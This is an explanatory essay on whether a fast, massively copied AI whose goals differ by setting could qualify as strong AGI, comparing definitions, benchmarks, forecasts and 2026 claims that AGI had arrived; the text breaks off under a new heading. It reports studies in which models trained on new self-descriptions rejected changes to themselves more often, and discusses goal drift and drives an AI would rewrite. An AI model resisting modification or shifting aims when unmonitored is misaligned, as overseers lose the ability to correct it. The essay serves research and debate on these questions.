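# Can a fast, copyable AI be strong AGI before its motives are stable?

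## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at about human level or above. The term became popular among computer scientists around 2000, and they still disagree about what qualifies. Some writers use "strong AGI" for a system that far exceeds the standard for AGI, but they don't agree on the ways it must exceed it. Most of the debate is about capability, meaning how many kinds of work the system can do, how well, and with how much supervision. A less familiar question is whether an AI could be strong AGI before its motives are stable.

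Suppose an AI system can do any desk job at expert level. It drafts contracts, debugs software, designs clinical trials and audits accounts as competently as good professionals do. Its speed multiple is 50, meaning it finishes a task 50 times as fast as a skilled person, so an analysis that would take that person a 40-hour week takes the system 48 minutes. Its copy count is a million, meaning up to a million copies can run at once on the available computers.

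The system's ultimate goals are harder to identify. In casual conversation, it tells users who ask that it wants to help whoever it is talking to. When a laboratory uses it for research, its answers rank the growth of knowledge above any one user's wishes. In the middle of a long, unmonitored job, it ranks finishing the job above everything else. Its conduct in each setting roughly matches its answer, so the differences can't be dismissed as careless wording. If the system could compare these drives and edit itself, it would rewrite some of them. The system is imaginary and the figures are round numbers.

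### Weights, instances and agents

The way developers build AI today makes this combination less strange. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections. Training produces the weights. Developers feed the model an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In later rounds, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such a model learns its tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Developers therefore can't find out what the model pursues by looking it up in the code.

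An instance is one running copy of a model. Its context is the material available to it while it works, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. *Real AGI*, an online essay about what the term AGI should mean, compares the context to a person's working memory. AI researchers now use the word "agent" for an AI system that makes plans and acts on them with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or handing tasks to other agents.

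The million copies in the example are therefore instances with the same weights and different contexts. Each context activates some of what training stored in the weights, which is how one model can give several answers about its ultimate aims.

Copyability also makes "what the system wants" ambiguous, because people can draw the boundary of the system in more than one place. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI identity forms, lists the instance, the model and the persona (the character that the model presents) among the coherent options. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers something closer to the single conversation, a virtual entity tied to one thread of memory rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts present-day language models, whose instances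 have no overview of one another, with Samantha, the AI character in the 2013 film *Her*, who knows how many conversations she is having at once.

In the example, counting each conversation as an agent gives a million agents, each of which may be fairly consistent, while counting the model as the agent gives a single inconsistent one.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether the example system would be strong AGI raises a verbal question, an empirical question and a practical question. Evidence that bears on one of them can be useless for the others.

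The verbal question is whether the system meets the definition of strong AGI. No experiment will answer it, since the facts about the system are given and only the meaning of the words is in doubt. There can still be reasons to prefer one meaning over another. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines AGI is also judging which abilities are worth having. A different definition could also change how officials apply the government strategies and policies that refer to AGI, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

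Whether an expert, fast and much-copied AI can lack settled goals is an empirical question. The training that produces expert work over long tasks may also resolve the conflicts among a system's drives, in which case nobody will ever build such an AI, or it may leave those conflicts in place. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a related dispute in a footnote, over whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. They argue that a definition is a bad way to settle this because it is an open question of fact. The same reasoning applies to motives. If a writer defines strong AGI as having settled goals, then every strong AGI has them by definition, but this doesn't show whether an expert, fast and much-copied system can lack them.

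The practical question is which milestone forecasters and safety researchers should watch. An economist may want the date at which AI can take over most office work, whatever goes on inside it. A safety researcher may care more about the point at which a system starts to revise its own aims. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) discusses a prominent plan for AI safety, which is to solve only as much of the alignment problem (getting AI to act on the goals people intend) as it takes to hand the rest of the research to AI systems safely. Researchers can leave the problem of motives that would not survive self-examination to the AIs only if those motives don't cause failures until after the hand-over. The example system could clearly do much of that research, but it has motives of this kind.

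People who run these questions together can end up arguing when they don't actually disagree. *What's a better term now that AGI is too vague*, a forum post, notes that some people put the risk of human extinction from AGI below 1% and others above 99%, and suggests that one big reason is that they have different things in mind. People who aren't worried are often picturing a tool, while those who are worried are often picturing something more like a new intelligent species.

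### AGI and strong AGI

Two recent international documents define AGI differently in their glossaries, and neither entry mentions motives. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AGI is a hypothetical AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a lower threshold, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. According to its entry, this implies that the AI is highly autonomous and can do most economically valuable remote work. According to an accompanying note, other authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and the entries only define the terms as the document itself uses them.

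The example system works at a computer because that is how AGI is now commonly pictured. Mitchell recalls that machines kept struggling to handle objects, and that common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

"Strong AGI" has no standard definition. A writer may use it for AI at expert level in nearly every field, for AI that is very fast or runs in very many copies, or for AI that needs no human supervision. The forum post about finding a better term uses it for a "fully general" AI that could think about any topic. Such an AI would have to keep learning by itself after training, and it would have its own beliefs and goals. Its alignment would also have to be stable when the system reflects on it. *Real AGI* gives a similar list as an acronym,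 "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Neither list includes speed or number of copies, and reflection is prominent in both.

So there is a prior disagreement about whether a definition of AGI should refer to a system's internals or only to what it can do. In a forum exchange titled *Why do you define “AGI” through its internals*, one participant grants that an AI might not need the ability to innovate in order to destroy humanity, but still holds that the difference between systems that have this ability and systems that only approximate it is real and worth tracking. His opponents would consider only what the system can do.

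### Searle's "strong AI"

"Strong AGI" can be confused with "strong AI", an older phrase from the philosopher John Searle about whether a program can have a mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) contrasted strong AI with "weak" AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and the program explains how human beings do the same.

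Searle rejected this with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to send symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers. He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the steps in his head. He would then be the whole system and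 would still understand no Chinese.

This argument takes perfect performance as given and leaves the question about the mind open. Searle could therefore accept everything in the description of the example system, including the expert work, the speed and the million copies, and still deny that it is strong AI. Conversely, Bergmann and Downie (2024), in IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, note that a conscious AI with the intellect of an ordinary person would be both strong AI and AGI without being superintelligent. They trace the frequent confusion to an assumption that consciousness must be either a requirement for general intelligence or a result of it. "Strong AGI" is, at least to begin with, a claim about capability, and a person can accept or reject it without a view on Searle's argument.

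The two subjects overlap in one respect. If Searle is right, running a program cannot by itself give a system desires any more than it can give it understanding, so "wants" must mean something weaker when applied to the example system. Chalmers offers terms for this weaker sense when he describes language models as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires".

### Motives, coherence and reflective stability

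A system's motivational structure is whatever in it determines what it pursues. In a person, this includes hunger, habits, loyalties, ambitions and promises. In an AI, it may be tendencies acquired in training, instructions in its context, an explicit goal, or some mixture of these. The term is deliberately broad so that it covers systems with no explicit goal.

What a model reports about its aims is only indirect evidence of this structure. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained language models on statements about what they are, then had them choose between options in hypothetical scenarios. The new self-descriptions changed the models' choices about modification, replacement, copying and the design of their successors. Some of the altered models rejected changes to themselves more often than the originals did. In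 *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), where models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, certain stated values held steady from the first version to the last, but the paper cautions that this does not by itself guarantee well-aligned behaviour. Because a model's answers can shift easily, or stay the same without telling us much about its conduct, the example stipulates that the system's behaviour varies along with what it professes.

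A coherent goal system is a set of motives that fit together well enough for one consistent set of preferences to describe them. Humans don't fit this definition very well. A man saves for his retirement and then buys a boat. A lawyer who at thirty wanted a partnership above all else leaves at forty to teach, and thinks her younger self was wrong about what mattered. Nobody doubts that these people are generally intelligent, though whether that should affect how we define AGI is a separate question. They also show task coherence, a more limited kind of consistency that means keeping to one aim for as long as a task lasts. The lawyer can pursue a single case for two years even while her larger ambitions conflict. Likewise, the example system could show task coherence in each of its million jobs without having a coherent goal system across them.

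A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it when able to examine and modify itself or to build a successor. A successor is a later AI that an AI builds, trains or turns itself into. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the idea with Gandhi. Gandhi's aversion to killing is reflectively stable because he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. He can foresee what he would do after taking it, and he objects to that now. A smoker's craving is not reflectively stable if she would gladly take a pill that removed it.

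An agent's motives can be reflectively stable without being coherent. A father torn between his work and his children might refuse any pill that weakened either attachment, because on reflection he would want to keep both despite the conflict. Stable motives can also be bad. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an AI that values only paperclips and would build only successors that share that value.

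Reflective stability applies to any feature of a system, including ones that have little to do with values. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes an AI whose code contains a search procedure that runs for exactly 100 steps. The designer's proof that the search is safe relies on that number. If more steps give better results, the AI has a reason to raise the limit, and if it does, the proof no longer covers the running system. The example system's drives are like that limit. They are part of how it works today, but it would remove some of them if it were free to edit itself. People who expect language models to lead to human-like but much faster AGIs disagree about what would replace those drives.

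Motives can also change without any such decision. Goal drift is an unintended change in what a system pursues over a long run, through its context, learning or reflection. An instance of the example system that works unattended for a week does as much as a person would in almost a year of working around the clock. Its aims may change in that time even if it never considers editing itself.

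## What definitions of AGI require of a system

Every definition of AGI sets some standard for breadth (how many kinds of task the system can handle), and most also set one for level (how well it handles them). Breadth and level vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models (AI systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Some definitions add requirements on speed, cost or independence from human help.

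The example system comfortably meets several of the best-known definitions of AGI. When it fails to meet one, this is usually because the definition includes physical work or learning on the job, and rarely because the system's motives are unstable.

### Goals that come from outside the system

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which the AI evaluation organisation METR quotes in its short guide *AGI*. He required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", to be able to learn and apply general knowledge, and to be "usable" for almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

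Speed was therefore part of the idea almost from the start, and the example system is very fast. Complexity is harder to judge, since Gubrud's phrase gives no way to compare a neural network with a brain. The word "usable" comes closest to a condition on motives, because a commander can't use a system that drops its assignment to pursue something else. But a system can be usable on every job even if its aims change from one job to the next, as the example system's do.

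In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a more precise definition. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes their summary of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. For example, a chess program might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments have a small K and so count for more. One that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes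 12 bits has a weight of 1/4,096. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

The environment's reward determines what counts as success, and the agent's motives don't appear in the formula. An agent that loves chess and one that plays only for the reward get the same V if they make the same moves. Motives affect the score only when they change what the agent does, for instance if it gives up reward to work on a private project. Since each instance of the example system works at whatever job it has, the system would probably score well, although many of the environments in the sum are nothing like desk work.

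The formula also measures intelligence by degree and sets no threshold for AGI. Being faster doesn't raise an agent's score, because the agent and the environment take turns, however long each turn takes. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a related test that can accommodate agents running at different speeds.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) also averages over tasks but rejects any universal weighting of them. A task consists of an environment and a scoring rule, and a system's generality is its average score over a stated mix of tasks, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. Majumdar argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies all of these. He also proves that a system can qualify as AGI on one mix of tasks and stop qualifying after an arbitrarily small change to the mix.

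Speed matters here because of the time budget. With a one-hour limit, the example system could finish an analysis that takes a human expert a working week, so the expert would fail. There is still no requirement about motives. Majumdar formalises autonomy by drawing goals at random from a fixed set and using a rule to convert each goal into a task for the agent.

### Matching human abilities

Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the subject in 2023 with "Levels of AGI", which ranks systems by comparing them with people. An "Emerging" AGI matches unskilled people. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means skilled at the task in question, so a system that works on contracts has to match lawyers. Todd quotes the paper's requirement for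 breadth as "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones".

The example system is at least a Competent AGI by this standard, and an Expert one if its work is better than that of nine professionals in ten. The metacognitive tasks, such as planning and knowing how confident to be in an answer, involve thinking about one's own thinking, but they don't test reflective stability. A system can judge accurately how sure it is of a diagnosis without ever having compared its drives. The DeepMind framework describes autonomy on a separate axis, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

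*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vague phrase "a wide range" with a list of abilities. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. It has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

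OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, and none for storing long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the project still showed only these two scores, so we can't tell from them how the models of 2026 would do.

Speed here means doing simple things quickly, such as reading a passage, comparing two items or reacting to a signal. Both models got 3 points for it. The domain contributes at most 10 points, so once the example system reaches the human standard, being 50 times as fast as a person adds nothing to its score. A zero in memory storage would limit the system to 90 even if it had full marks everywhere else, and its description doesn't specify whether it retains what it learns. It has far more specialist knowledge than the definition requires,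 because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose one educated person as the standard rather than the combined skills of a whole economy. None of the ten domains covers motivation.

Adding up scores treats generality as having many abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a correlation: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer collected published results for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found the same tendency. Among the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models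 that specialise in reasoning arrived.

The last figure comes from only four models, and newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which inflates the correlations. This meaning of "general" also can't be used to determine whether one particular system is AGI, because a correlation describes a population of models.

Other definitions are based on what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in 2005 for building systems that could "learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs" that people do. A more ambitious version requires a single design whose copies could run the whole economy. The copies would learn each trade through practice, much as people have done with brains that have barely changed in 100,000 years, so engineers wouldn't have to gather new data or build a new model for every occupation.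 Together, the copies could also invent new science and technology without human help.

The example system doesn't meet this standard if its developers trained it in advance for every desk job, however good its work is. It would have to master unfamiliar jobs by itself, including manual trades if it had a suitable robot body. It would also have to take initiative and change its plans when they fail, so it must have motives of some kind, though they don't have to agree with one another.

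### Doing the work

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that you would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, which makes cost matter as well as quality. Sarma and colleagues note that the charter doesn't specify which tasks count or how many amount to "most". The example system only does desk work, so it qualifies if desk work makes up most of the valuable work in the economy and the system needs little supervision. "Highly autonomous" describes how much help a system needs with a job and doesn't require the system to have aims beyond that job.

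METR's definition avoids the problem of physical labour by requiring AGI to automate "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including complex projects that last for months. The example system seems to fit, since it would take 10 hours to do a project that takes a person about 500 working hours, or three months. It does need task coherence, because a system that changed its aim halfway through a project would not finish it. This constrains its motives, but only for one project at a time. METR treats ability and goals as separate in its discussion of risks, and warns of AGI's "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals".

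Sarma and colleagues also identify a family of definitions based on "independently formulating and pursuing complex goals across diverse domains". Motives matter more in these definitions than in the economic ones because the system must form its own goals. But those goals need not be consistent. One instance of the example system might set out to advance science and another to please its user, and both would be formulating and pursuing goals. Sarma and colleagues add that a system could satisfy an economic definition without this kind of agency. The forum post goes further than any of these definitions by requiring stable alignment in a fully general AI.

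A few definitions measure a system's effects rather than its abilities. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% world economic growth, along with the related idea of "transformative AI", which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The example system could fail all of these for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as its owner keeping it in a laboratory or regulators forbidding its use.

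### How the bar moves the date

Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades because the forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first appearance of a capability, its wide deployment, and its measurable effects on society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

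Surveys of AI researchers usually refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard, that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The example system would meet the older definition if most professions are desk jobs, but it fails the newer one because it can't fix a roof.

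Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. Full automation meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues say full automation comes later because it also requires deployment, but respondents were told to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Taken literally, the two questions should have almost the same answer, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording, so it shouldn't be read as the time machines would need to become more capable.

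Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, tries to avoid vague wording by giving each question a checklist. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass four tests:

- It convinces judges in a text conversation that it is human, in a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver Loebner Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
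- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with few such exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI system" has a harder list:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
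- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The example system would probably pass the tests on the first list if it learns games as readily as office work. The model car requirement on the second list is an obstacle. The system's conflicting accounts of its ultimate aims need not make it fail either list, because each judge in a Turing test sees only one conversation.

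On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second date is about four years later because its list of requirements is more demanding. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They suspect that the need for checkable criteria biases the site towards early dates, since narrow criteria are easier to meet than broad ones.

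The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates in its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI in the survey, a system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by then that it exists.

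The institute's experts expect AGI about 17 years later than forecasters on the Metaculus question that requires a robot, even though the institute's definition doesn't require one. One explanation is that beating the best tenth of professionals in every occupation is far harder than passing four tests. But the forecasters are also different people, and Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree widely about timing even when they share a definition. The dates therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the difference in definitions.

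### The definitions side by side

The table shows what each definition requires and whether the example system meets it. A dash means that the wording above sets no requirement.

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Speed | Copies or cost | Independence | Motives | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Industrial and military work that needs intelligence | Rivals the brain in complexity | Rivals the brain | – | – | Must be usable | Probably; "complexity" is unclear |
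| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | A matter of degree | – | – | Acts alone in each environment | Environment supplies the goal | High score likely; no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | – | Cost, on Todd's reading | High | – | Depends on the share of desk work and on supervision |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | – | – | Separate scale | – | Yes |
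| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | 10 points of 100 | – | – | – | Yes, if it also has the memory and senses |
| Learner of any job | Every job | Human | – | Many copies of one design | Learns without engineers | Initiative | Only if it can learn new jobs by itself |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | – | – | Carries out months-long projects | Must keep to the task | Yes |
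| Goal-pursuit family | Diverse domains | – | – | – | Chooses its own methods | Must form goals | Yes, if it starts projects itself |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Every task | Better than workers | – | Cheaper than workers | Unaided | – | No, because of physical work |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Varies by test | Limit on time to learn a game | – | – | – | Probably |
| Metaculus, first general system | Four tests, one with a robot | Varies by test | – | – | Assembles the model itself | – | Not without a robot body |
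| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Above the 90th percentile of professionals | – | – | – | – | Only if it is that good in all of them |

Few definitions have an entry in the speed or copies column, and even fewer give a number, although speed and copying distinguish the example system from a human expert. A system can meet every requirement in the motives column and still have drives that it would rewrite on reflection.

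### Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

The dispute over whether AGI already exists intensified sharply after OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, so their claims are hard to check against any row of the table.

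The most striking evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Even so, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation's reason is that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

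Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, also relied on breadth. In his reply to Huang, he cited a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws the opposite conclusion from breadth. He told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. He thinks language differs from other specialised skills because learning to predict text requires so much knowledge of the world, and a system that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, how well a system performs is a separate matter, and the example system was AGI long before it became an expert.

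Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed with him in the same article. Joscha Bach objected that today's models need most of the internet to learn, whereas he thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and still learn and reason better. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, found that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He values the speed but finds that the model lacks a creative spark. He would presumably want more from the example system than its speed multiple of 50.

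Todd argued earlier in 2026 that AGI had not arrived, mainly because of the level at which models performed. He said the models of the time were superhuman at recalling information but worse than almost anyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, or dealing with people who try to cheat them. Todd's list predates Astra, so some of it may be out of date. The principle behind it is that great strength in some areas can't make up for failure in others. Google DeepMind took a more cautious position than OpenAI in September. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said AGI is close.

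The claims became bolder in November. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, tried Anthropic's newest model before its launch and described the result in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer, which is close to the description of the example system. He asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, and it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. When he asked it to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. The example system has no such gaps in its desk work, so it would fully meet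 his definition.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the best scientists at the start of the year, but now is mostly smarter. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that he offered no specific evidence and that researchers may need years to check the many mathematical proofs OpenAI has published. Even if Altman is right about science, he would have to address other kinds of work to show that AGI exists.

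Elon Musk went further and announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had said that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Musk did not name a model or a criterion. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His objection concerns both physical work and speed of learning. It would count against the example system under the definition of AGI as a learner of any job, but not under METR's or DeepMind's definition.

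Others thought the missing element was independence. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (27 November 2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as machine-verified and says that AI has clearly crossed a threshold, but notes that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. The example system can do any research people give it, but its description doesn't specify whether it would choose the problems. If it did, its conflicting drives might lead different instances to choose different problems.

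## Speed and number of copies as thresholds

Forecasters who study how AI might take over AI research need more detail about speed and number of copies than most definitions of AGI give, because a laboratory with a million fast researchers would progress very differently from a laboratory with one. Some of these forecasters have given figures for both, which we can compare with the example system.

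### The numbers that forecasters use

The best-known thresholds are those for the "superhuman coder", a milestone in *AI 2027*. In this scenario, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, a company's AIs gradually take over its research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research, with two further conditions. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also finish its tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

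At a company with 1,000 research engineers, this means 30,000 agents that together do as much coding as 900,000 of its best engineers. The 5% limit leaves most of the computing power free for training new models and running experiments.

The example system has enough copies for any company with up to about 33,000 research engineers, if all the copies fit within the 5%. It's less clear whether the system is fast enough. It is 50 times as fast as a skilled person, but Lifland and Jurkovic compare the AI with the best engineer. If that engineer works twice as fast as an ordinary skilled one, the system is only 25 times as fast as she is, which is too slow for a superhuman coder.

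The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, later moved away from these two thresholds of 30. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the "automated coder" as its main coding milestone. This is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. An AI passes the test if one of today's AI companies would progress as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. A few very fast copies could pass, or many slow ones.

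The same model includes a broader milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs on half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't need enough copies to do all of them at once.

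Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses absolute numbers instead in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" can work alone for weeks on a task, and the computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The example system's speed is within this range, and its number of copies is close to Amodei's figure. But Amodei has also compared such a population to a country of geniuses, while each copy of the example system is only as capable as an ordinary good professional.

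Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* includes speed and number of copies among the differences between AGI and superintelligence. It defines "full" AGI as performing at or above the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. It describes superintelligence as, at minimum, a large number of such AGIs, each running at 100 times human speed, with enormous memories and excellent coordination. The example system falls short on both expertise and speed.

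What the figures in these definitions measure matters more than their exact values. An AI 29 times as fast as the best engineer would have nearly the same effects as one 30 times as fast.

### Task speed, token speed and cost

Token speed is the rate at which a language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Task speed is the rate at which it gets work done. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that their figure of 30 is a task speed, so the agents don't have to write or think 30 times as fast as people. Amodei's range is closer to a token speed because it measures how fast the AI absorbs information and generates actions. He adds that the physical world, or the software the AI uses, may respond too slowly for it to use that speed fully.

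The gap between the two speeds can be large. Suppose a programmer spends an hour on a task, half of it thinking and typing and half of it waiting for tests to run. A model that thinks and types 50 times as fast needs 36 seconds for the first half, but the tests still take 30 minutes, so its task speed is just under 2. A model can also lose time by reasoning at length about something a person would see immediately, or save time by remembering a fact that a person would have to look up.

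Cost is separate from speed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in early 2025 that AIs finished METR's test tasks about 5 times as fast as people on average. The AIs were about 30 times cheaper on the median task but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, which suggests that a minority of tasks accounted for much of the cost. An owner can also pay for better results without losing time, because ten copies attempting the same problem in parallel cost ten times as much as one but finish just as soon.

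In their simpler forecasting model, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AIs able to do all the coding would need about four more months of progress to become fast and cheap enough, with a likely range from two weeks to two and a half years. They expected AIs to take longer to become able to do the work at all, so they didn't expect speed to be the main obstacle.

The example system's multiple of 50 is for the speed of completing whole tasks, so it accounts for waiting within a task but not for waiting between tasks, such as the years between designing a clinical trial and seeing its results.

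### How copy count follows from computing power

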